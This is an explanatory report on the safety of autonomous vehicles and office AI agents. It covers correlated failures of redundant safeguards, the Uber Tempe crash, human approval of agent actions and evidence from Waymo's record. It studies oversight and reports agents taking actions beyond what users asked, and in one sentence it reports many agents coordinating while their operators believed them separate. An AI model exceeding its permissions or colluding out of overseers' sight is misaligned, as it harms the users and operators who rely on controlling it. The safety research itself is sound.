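The remote override and the emergency stop both need an operator to notice the danger and act. If one person is responsible for both, both can fail when that person is distracted. The anomaly detector may also have the same blind spot as the driving program, in which case it adds no protection against this error.

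| Assumption | Calculation | Expected frequency |
|---|---|---|
| All four safeguards are independent | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 1 in 1,000,000 years |
| The operator counts only once | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 years |
| The detector also shares the AI's blind spot | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 years |

The second result only just meets the target, and the third is ten times too high. These assumptions are pessimistic, because the person at the remote controls may not be the person nearest the button, and the detector may catch some of the errors. But without evidence about shared failures, the factory can't tell whether the vehicle meets its target.

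Another row of the worksheet has a similar problem. It covers a person who unexpectedly enters the vehicle's path, and gives a rate of one collision in ten million years, against a target of one in a million years. Two of the safeguards, a safety laser scanner and the separate LiDAR system, each have a failure probability of 0.01. Both use laser light, so the same dust could blind them. If they always failed together, the rate would be one collision in 100,000 years, again ten times the target.

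Safety studies of fuel depots have also treated linked checks as independent. After an overfilled petrol tank led to an explosion at Buncefield in England in 2005, regulators asked British depots for layer of protection analysis (LOPA) studies. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) describes one in which an operator read the tank level from a gauge and a colleague checked it by dipping the tank. The analysts gave each person an error probability of 0.001 and multiplied the two to get one in a million. HSE's specialists consider even 0.001 very low for an operator. They also expect two people who work together to influence each other, so a second check may add little.

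Chambers and Pearson also say that a depot cannot claim credit for a gauge's high-level alarm when that gauge's failure is the initiating event. By the same reasoning, the vehicle's anomaly detector should get no credit in the drift row if it is part of the navigation system that has drifted. The relevant standard may allow safeguards to share a component that is far less likely to fail than their other components. A shared vision program would be hard to justify this way, because it may well be the part most likely to fail.

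### What a small correlation does

Most pairs of safeguards are probably neither fully independent nor fully dependent. If they fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both fail is:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between their failures and is zero if the failures are independent. The anomaly detector's failure probability, p₁, is 0.1, and the LiDAR system's, p₂, is 0.01. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the chance of a joint failure from 0.001 to about 0.004. With the operator counted once, the drift row would then give four collisions in 100,000 years, four times the target. At a correlation of about 0.3, the highest possible for these two probabilities, the detector would fail every time the LiDAR system did, so it would add no protection.

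Correlation between failures takes away more of the benefit of a second safeguard when both safeguards are very reliable. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) shows that two safeguards with the same small failure probability p fail together with a probability of about ρp + p², where ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each fails once in 10,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million. With a correlation of 0.01, they fail together about once in a million. At that correlation, adding the second safeguard reduces the failure rate by a factor of at most about 100, however reliable the safeguards are.

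Two safeguards that share no parts can still have correlated failures, because some situations are difficult for both. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that even independent models are more likely to fail together on hard tasks. Suppose a tenth of the vehicle's encounters with people happen in bad light, and two detectors each independently miss half of those people but nobody else. Each detector misses 5% of people overall, and both miss 2.5%, which is ten times the 0.25% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates.

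The paper's method adjusts for difficulty to find models that fail together more often than difficulty alone would explain. This helps in choosing a better pair, but the factory's risk calculation has to include all joint failures, whatever their cause.

### How often AI models fail together

Much of the recent evidence comes from language models answering test questions, so it is more relevant to the office agent than to the vehicle. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models from nine families of providers. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mix of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. If the office used two models to check outgoing messages and each missed 10% of the bad ones, about 4.4% of the bad messages would get past both at a correlation of 0.38, compared with 1% if the models' errors were independent.

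Using models from different companies helped only a little. On the easier tests, the correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 between families. On the harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

Chen also gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models. All of the models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), whereas a statistical model based on the correlation between each pair of models predicted 2.3%. With so few shared failures, the true rate could be between about 3% and 8%.

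Pairwise correlations can be misleading because they do not determine how often three or more safeguards all fail together. Suppose three safeguards each fail on 10 of 100 demands, and each pair fails together on exactly one. Any two of them look independent, but the shared failures may all fall on the same demand, in which case nothing stops the accident, or on three different demands, in which case at least one safeguard works every time. A site with three safeguards therefore has to test all three together.

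Upgrading to a more accurate model may reduce errors, but a larger share of those that remain may get past a second model checking its work. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

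In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Safeguards do not have to vote, so the office could let any one checker block a message. This would catch more bad messages than a majority vote, but the office would also have to deal with every checker's false alarms.

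A company that wants a second model that fails differently should measure the difference rather than just choose a model from another maker. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by how well a program could compress their answers together, which indicates how many patterns the texts share. The most different pairs still agreed on wrong answers more often than chance, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of the answers predicted this agreement much less well. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether choosing models this way makes a combined system more reliable.

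### Separately written programs

A company might instead have several teams independently write their own versions of the safety monitor. In 1986, Leveson and John Knight tested this idea with 27 programmers at two universities. The programmers worked alone, using the same specification, but their programs failed together far more often than they would have if the failures were independent.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They ran each of the 48 programs that passed an entry test on a million random inputs, and 27 never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced about 115 such inputs. Different agents often produced the same fault. Of the 158 pairs of failing programs from different agents, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.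 Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

Combining programs still reduced failures. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs, while a group of three that took a majority vote failed on 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group on 419. A vote removes a mistake only if no more than one of the three programs makes it. These results support the engineers who want several safeguards, but they don't justify multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities.

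### Copies share their faults

Copies of one model make even more similar errors than different models do. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated unknown quantities. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. Averaging 30 answers is only about as useful as averaging 1.65 independent ones when the correlation is 0.59, or 1.1 when it is 0.91.

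If the office uses a second copy of its agent to check messages, the copy may notice a random slip but will probably repeat a misunderstanding. Kim and colleagues found a related problem when they used one model to grade others. The grader accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. In the factory, vehicles running the same software may all misread the same reflective floor, so a second vehicle is a poor safeguard against the first one's error.

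Agents may also act together when their operators believe they are separate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR, reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents did so.

### Different sensors

The vehicle can use safeguards that work on different physical principles, which should make shared failures less common. Gottschalk and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea with image-recognition programs. When pairs of programs learned handwritten letters from the same data, their errors had a correlation of 0.71. Separate training data reduced it to 0.58, while changing the program's structure made almost no difference. In a test with three-dimensional digits, giving each program a different view, as a stand-in for different sensors, helped more, but the errors were still not independent. The programs were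 small and the tasks simple, so the exact figures may not apply to a modern vehicle.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) classifies the faults of real cameras, LiDAR and radar by cause. Fog scatters light and can affect both cameras and LiDAR, whereas radar works well in bad weather. Temperature changes can shift the calibration of LiDAR and radar. Two faults can also occur at once, but earlier studies have mostly examined a single sensor or a single condition. The classification does not include joint failure rates, so a factory cannot use it to choose a value for ρ.

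Chambers's worksheet describes the separate LiDAR system as a different type of sensor, but the vehicle already navigates with cameras and LiDAR. A surface that reflects laser light poorly could cause errors in both systems. A bumper switch has less in common with the driving program because it does not have to recognise anything. Staff in a hurry might still disable both the bumper switch and the separate LiDAR system.

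### Testing safeguards together

Engineers can find out how often safeguards fail together by exposing them all to the same conditions and recording which ones fail. Possenti and colleagues have published a toolkit that adds faults to recorded sensor data, with 41 routines for cameras, 27 for LiDAR and 26 for radar, at four levels of severity. An engineer could add fog to the camera and LiDAR recordings of the same scene and count how often both detectors miss a person. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes testing AI-written programs jointly, because studies of correctness or variety do not show whether the programs fail independently.

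Proving that joint failures are rare takes many tests. In the drift row, the navigation error occurs 0.1 times a year, so the vehicle meets its target only if the four safeguards fail together at most once in 10,000 demands. To be 95% confident of this, the factory would need about 30,000 realistic tests without a joint failure, but no operator will respond to that many staged emergencies. Testing each safeguard separately takes far fewer trials, but Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system. A smaller set of deliberately difficult tests can still reveal a shared weakness, though it cannot establish the yearly risk.

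Incident records can provide some of the missing evidence if they show which safeguards worked, which failed and which never had to act. Suppose the anomaly detector missed 50 navigation errors, and the LiDAR system then failed to stop the vehicle in five of those cases. The LiDAR system's probability of failure when the detector has missed an error would be about 0.1, ten times the figure in the worksheet.

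Once one safeguard has stopped the vehicle, such records can't show whether the others would have worked. Engineers can replay the recorded sensor data through the other automatic safeguards to find out, but they can't do the same for the operator. Chambers and Pearson's examples of good evidence include performance records from the site itself and from similar sites. A single factory will rarely have enough joint failures to estimate their rate, so owners of the same model of vehicle would have to pool their records, including near misses in which only one safeguard worked.

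## Can trained people still act as the safeguard?

Under all five views, people still do some of the safety work. Some supervise an agent by watching it or approving its actions. Others work beside it, like the fitters who share a shop floor with the self-driving vehicle. Someone may also have to take over when the agent fails.

Engineers who extend the existing SMS rely on all three jobs, through remote operators, staff briefings and manual overrides. An STPA team treats people who supervise or take over as controllers within the system. Safety monitors depend less on people, but their "confirm" rules still need a clerk who reads each request properly. An agent that judges its own risk may also pass doubtful cases to a clerk. The UN rules cover some cars that need a person ready to take over.

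### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with an experimental Uber driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take control in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and cameras:

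| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; the system classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "unknown object" and vehicle | |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, at first stationary, then travelling along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | |
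| 1.2 | Predicts a bicycle in the car's path, too late to steer around; holds back braking for one second | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not tell that the woman was crossing. Its designers had also not allowed for people who cross outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay to prevent violent braking at false alarms and expected the operator to deal with real emergencies, but the system did not warn her when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could avoid the collision, not to make the impact less severe.

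The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled during automated driving, partly because its radars and Uber's might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to react. It found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone.

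The NTSB also found that Uber had contributed to the crash through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against "automation complacency", the tendency to pay too little attention to a machine that usually works. It attributed all three failings to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were that the woman crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently.

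Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department or dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it had removed the second employee from each car, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. The NTSB recommended that Uber finish setting up an SMS with the same four components as in aviation. The company had started work on one and expected it to take four to five years.

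### Would better training have prevented it?

More of the same training probably would not have prevented the Uber crash. Uber's programme lasted at least three weeks and included a closed course where motorised dummies simulated jaywalkers. Trainees learned to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. The operator had passed the training, completed the route 73 times in automated mode and received an award for her performance. The NTSB ruled out inexperience and unfamiliarity with the system as factors.

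Most of the changes Uber made afterwards would help even when an operator forgets or ignores the training. Uber put a second person back in the car and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. A new camera system sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two.

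Appicharla (2026), in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, warns that hindsight leads people to overestimate what they would have foreseen. But Uber had a warning, because it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained nine, but supervisors still checked the videos infrequently, usually after someone had reported a problem. Appicharla argues that an SMS has to look for organisational and human causes as well as technical ones. An SMS that used the 18 cases to examine the job as well as the individual operators might have led Uber to restore the second operator before the crash.

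### Staying alert and taking over

The NTSB's review of earlier research found evidence of complacency in simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People were less complacent in simple tasks, but they were worse at detecting failures when failures were rare. The NTSB concluded that "humans are very poor at this task". A supplier that improves its driving program may therefore make the person supervising it less attentive.

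The Tempe operator's response times varied with the warning she had. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert that it was about to disengage, and she took control three seconds later. In the crash itself, she began to steer about one second after looking up and to brake after about 1.7 seconds. These are single observations of one person, but they show how much a takeover depends on early warning.

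A similar delay would matter in the factory. At 1.5 metres per second, a vehicle with the automatic monitor described earlier needs a separation distance of 2.8 metres if its brakes act after 0.2 seconds. If a person has to apply the brakes and takes 1.7 seconds, the distance grows to about 7.5 metres. That figure leaves out radio delays and assumes that the operator is already looking at the right screen. An operator can help a vehicle that is stuck behind a pallet, but cannot be the main protection for a fitter who steps out from behind a rack.

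*Considering human/machine interactions*, guidance from the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, asks developers to identify both the training people need and the hazards of handing over control. It emphasises how much the person must know about the situation at handover.

Operators also need practice. *Human factors in the age of AI* (Vatn and Myklebust, 2026) cites medical research in which reliance on AI reduced people's own performance. An operator who takes over only when the program fails gets little practice and mostly difficult cases. The factory could schedule regular manual driving, but this would take time and bring its own risks. Vatn and Myklebust also say that few international standards deal with human factors in AI safety, so a site has little to check its arrangements against.

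### One operator and several vehicles

Remote supervision saves money mainly when one person can look after several machines. But *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality display for controlling drones, explains that as a fleet grows, the operator has to keep switching between individual drones and the overall mission, which can increase workload and reduce awareness of what is happening.

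Researchers use a measure called fan-out to estimate the largest fleet one person can control. In its simplest form, fan-out is how long a machine can work on one round of attention, divided by how long that attention takes. If each factory vehicle needs one minute of help in every 50, the fan-out is 50.

This average is too optimistic for safety because vehicles may need help at the same time. Suppose their requests are independent and each vehicle needs the operator 2% of the time. With five vehicles, the chance that the operator is already helping another one when a request arrives is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%. With 20 vehicles, it is 1 − 0.98¹⁹, or about 32%, although the fleet is still well below the fan-out limit. A short wait is harmless if the vehicle is stuck in an empty aisle, but not if it is blocking a fire exit. If a bad software update affects the whole fleet, the requests will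 not be independent and may all arrive at once.

*Introducing ROADS* (2025), which compares ways to control automated vehicles remotely at road works, lists questions that earlier researchers had raised. They include how many vehicles one person can manage, how hard it is to understand several situations in an emergency, and how many extra operators a site needs while someone is taking over one vehicle. Time lost switching between vehicles also matters. Until a site has measured these things with its own vehicles, it would be safer to size the fleet for the highest simultaneous demand on operators than for the average.

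### Working beside a robot

Nobody can teach a worker exactly what a self-driving vehicle will do, but training can cover what stays the same: its top speed, its slow zones, the location of the stop buttons and its sensors' blind spots. Workers can also learn which changes affect the vehicle, such as a newly polished floor, and how to report odd behaviour. This training is most useful when the site enforces the fixed limits automatically, because a worker who has learned that the vehicle always slows at a corner is in more danger if one day it doesn't.

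Heinold, Funk and colleagues (2023), in *OSH related risks and opportunities for industrial human-robot interaction*, list predictability, transparency, familiarity, trust and a sense of control as influences on whether workers feel safe. They add that too much information can make it harder for workers to identify what is important. Workers also tend to trust robots more after spending time with them.

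But familiarity may put people at greater risk even as they worry less, if it leads them to stand closer to the vehicle or to tape over a sensor as Carrie's co-workers did.

Signals from the machine can help if they are simple and mean the same thing every time. For example, the vehicle could project an arrow on the floor before it turns. Even if glare means it wrongly classifies the floor ahead as open space, the arrow still shows where it is about to go, and a fitter can step aside. A green light to show that the vehicle has detected someone would be riskier, because it depends on the perception that may have failed. A fitter who trusts a false green light may stay in the vehicle's path. The arrow doesn't help someone facing the other way, so it can supplement the separation distance but not replace it.

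### Approving a software agent's actions

People usually supervise the office agent by answering prompts, and many stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had switched on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which drew on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, similarly found that how closely people monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and how tired or short of time they are.

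Even a careful reader can miss a dangerous request if the approval prompt describes only the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a report, then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the recipient and the tool are both allowed.

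They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Everyone made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| Information in the prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
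| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Giving reviewers more information clearly helped, but the benefit of stating the combined effect is less certain. After adjustment, reviewers did 7.9 percentage points better with it than with the log, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on links across several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display.

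A clerk who spent 33 seconds on each message would need almost two hours to review 200. The clerk might also do worse than the volunteers, who knew they were reviewing an agent for about 20 minutes and found that, on average, half the requests were unsafe. Complacency is more likely in an office where one message in 1,000 is unsafe.

Standing rules reduce the number of prompts, but people may not use them to decide anything. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without a professional software background. They supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

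The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but participants who used them blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than people who reviewed each action individually. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then often said yes when asked. People had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. For the office agent, a "never" rule on sending records to unknown addresses would probably protect customers better than an "ask" rule that a busy clerk answers 30 times a day.

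The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the most advanced agents are also becoming harder to supervise, because several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

### The chance of failure and the chance of harm

A company that wants fewer accidents can try to make the agent fail less often, or try to stop its failures from causing harm. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, separate the two in a formula published in February 2026:

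expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E(S | H)

P(F) is the chance that the system fails, P(H | F, A) is the chance that a failure causes harm at automation level A (from 0 to 1), and E(S | H) is the average severity of the harm. Under the model's assumptions, P(H | F, A) equals the chance that a wrong output takes effect before anyone stops it.

Srivastava and Sah score automation on three scales: who makes the decision, how hard it is for people to override it, and how slowly they detect a failure. The overall level is the highest of the three scores. If a clerk approves each of the office agent's messages, the first score is 0.5. But if the company typically learns of a leak weeks later, the detection score might be 0.9, which would make the overall level 0.9 despite the clerk's approval.

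Srivastava and Sah use the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a software error reactivated old code. They estimate that a five-minute kill switch and human approval of unusual orders would have reduced the expected loss to about $74 million, and that better testing would have reduced it to $45 million. These estimates illustrate their formula but are not evidence for either remedy, because they assumed the probabilities. They have not yet tested the model on data.

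They also say that a company can reduce the first two terms independently, but the research on complacency casts doubt on this. Suppose the office agent sends 10,000 messages a month, 1% of them are wrong, and the clerk misses 20% of the wrong ones. That makes 20 harmful messages a month. If a better model cuts the error rate to 0.1%, the formula gives two a month, provided the clerk stays as careful as before. If the clerk becomes less careful and misses 60%, there will be six. The upgrade is still worthwhile, but it prevents less harm than the company expected.

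### Accidents that people prevent

Defenders of human supervision can fairly object that accident reports are a biased sample. The Tempe crash led to a long report because the operator failed, but there may be nothing to investigate when an operator brakes in time.

The NTSB's report includes one partial success. On an earlier trip, an oncoming vehicle entered the lane of an Uber test car, and the operator took control and steered away. The test car hit a parked car instead, which was presumably better than a head-on collision. It is unknown whether the driving system would have avoided the oncoming vehicle by itself. Srivastava and Sah's formula leaves out harm caused by a person's intervention, as in this case, because it counts harm only after the system has failed.

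Uber's operators said they routinely encountered jaywalkers during automated driving, and the fleet had covered the Tempe route about 50,000 times. None of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents across Uber's test fleet involved a car hitting a pedestrian, although the system was poor at predicting where jaywalkers would go. Attentive operators may be much of the reason, but the report does not give the number of times they stepped in.

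People also stopped the losses at Knight Capital, though late. In Yan's study, people who approved each action blocked about 5.6 percentage points more of the excessive actions than an automated reviewer did, but this difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the results. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the volunteers with the best display refused 91 of 120 unsafe requests.

Automatic checks can do better on some of the same problems. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitor block actions directly, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The monitor still missed about one in ten violations in their tests, and a reviewer who relies on its summary may miss the same ones. A clerk who knows the customers might notice a request that makes no sense even though it breaks no rule.

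These successes mostly involve people who had a specific decision to make or an obvious danger in front of them. The factory could give its operator a similar job by having the vehicle stop by itself and the operator decide whether it is safe to restart. The operator would then have time to look around the aisle, and a moment's inattention would reduce the factory's output instead of injuring a fitter.

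## How much operating evidence is enough, and does it survive change?

If nobody can predict what an agent will do, a long record of safe operation might substitute for a prediction. For example, car insurers cannot foresee how a customer will react to a swerving lorry, but they charge less after ten years without a claim. Whether this works for an agent depends on how rare the harm is, how much the agent operates, and what has changed since the record began.

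### The rule of three

Take a vehicle that has a collision with probability p in each unit of exposure, such as a year of operation. If the units are independent, the chance of n units without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

e^(−np) = 0.05

np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were above 3/n, a run of n trials with no failures would occur less than one time in 20. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

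In Chambers's worksheet, the target for collisions caused by drift was one in 100,000 years. Showing that a vehicle meets this target takes about 300,000 vehicle-years without a collision, which would take a fleet of 100 vehicles 3,000 years. One collision during that time would raise the requirement to about 474,000 vehicle-years.

These figures also assume that each unit of exposure adds new information. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that an assessor who doubts this needs more further testing after a run of consecutive failures than after the same number of scattered ones. Records without failures have a similar weakness, because a factory learns little more from a vehicle's thousandth pass of the same rack in the same light than from its first few.

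### What robotaxis have shown

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to road deaths. Google's self-driving cars had by then covered about 1.3 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no worse than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same 100 cars.

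Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It publishes these comparisons with human drivers:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

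The first row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 the baseline predicts, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The count includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

Waymo built the human baseline from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It included only passenger vehicles, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. It also raised the human rate for injury crashes, because people don't report about 32% of them to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than the human baseline.

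The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read each crash report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. By that standard, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is 90% fewer injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures cover different years and different kinds of crash, but the gap shows how much the result depends on what a study counts.

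Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, points out that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The comparison also uses the average human driver as its baseline, so it does not show how the taxis would do against the UN's "competent and careful" driver.

These results are strong evidence that Waymo's taxis injure fewer people than average drivers on the same city streets, but they do not establish whether the taxis also kill fewer. RAND's figure of 275 million miles applies only if nobody dies over that distance, and Waymo still considers its mileage too small to compare fatal crashes separately.

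### New places and new weather

An accident rate is an average over the conditions in which the agent has worked:

R = Σ wᵢrᵢ

An agent's overall accident rate is Σwᵢrᵢ, where wᵢ is the share of working time spent in condition i and rᵢ is the accident rate in that condition. Moving the agent changes the shares even if its software stays the same. For example, a factory vehicle might have one near miss per 10,000 hours on dry floors and 100 on wet ones. It would then average about 2 near misses per 10,000 hours at a site where floors are wet 1% of the time, and about 21 where they are wet 20% of the time. A change of season can also change the shares. A record from April to September includes little low sun and few wet boots.

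Waymo recalled 3,791 driverless taxis after one entered a flooded road during severe weather in San Antonio, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). On faster roads, the software could slow down for standing water and then drive into it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) says Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a full remedy.

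In June 2026, NHTSA (2026) announced another recall, this time because taxis might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and keep driving at speed. Waymo's crash comparison excludes freeways, so its hundreds of millions of miles on city streets could not have revealed this fault.

### An update that changes a few situations

In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed by Waymo, describes how this interacted with an older feature that kept its taxis from blocking buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, and stay stopped until the lights go off. With the new predictions, a taxi that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on.

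The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October and installed a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. By then Waymo had received 12 citations. Nobody had been hit, so the fault would not have appeared in crash statistics.

Waymo then needed evidence that the correction worked. In January 2026, a taxi in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the taxi passed the bus while children were boarding, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the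 correction had worked, because most of the violations came after the correction. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. The strength of that evidence depends on how many stopped school buses its taxis have met since then, and few school buses run in summer.

A hypothetical update to the factory vehicle shows why such faults are hard to find in an overall record. Five vehicles make 500 deliveries a day between them, and their safety monitors have to correct a mistake in one delivery per 1,000. The supplier then sends an update that makes the vehicles worse at recognising people who push trolleys. They meet such a person in one delivery out of 500, and now make a mistake in one out of ten of those meetings. The overall rate becomes:

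0.998 × 0.001 + 0.002 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0012

Over 100 days, the factory would expect 60 mistakes instead of the previous 50. Chance alone often produces a difference that large. But the fault becomes obvious if the log records what the vehicle was facing each time, because about ten of the mistakes will involve trolleys. At the old rate, there would have been one trolley mistake in about 1,000 days.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies the related problem of logs that record failures but not their type. For example, a monitor's four errors in 50,000 decisions could be four unnecessary stops or four failures to stop for a person. The paper shows mathematically that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

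Knowing what an update affects also makes retesting much faster. To show that mistakes with trolleys are again below one in 1,000, the factory needs 3,000 meetings without a mistake. That would take 3,000 working days at the normal rate, but only 100 hours if the supplier stages the meetings on a test floor at two minutes each. But it is hard to know which situations an update affects. In the school bus case, a change to one part of the software caused bad behaviour through its effect on another part.

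### How much of the old record still counts

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test results as support for a reliability claim only if they come from the same version of the software. Under that rule, a fleet that gets new software every few weeks would rarely have a useful record. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, because splitting them by release would leave too few for firm conclusions, and uses separate tests to decide whether each new release is ready.

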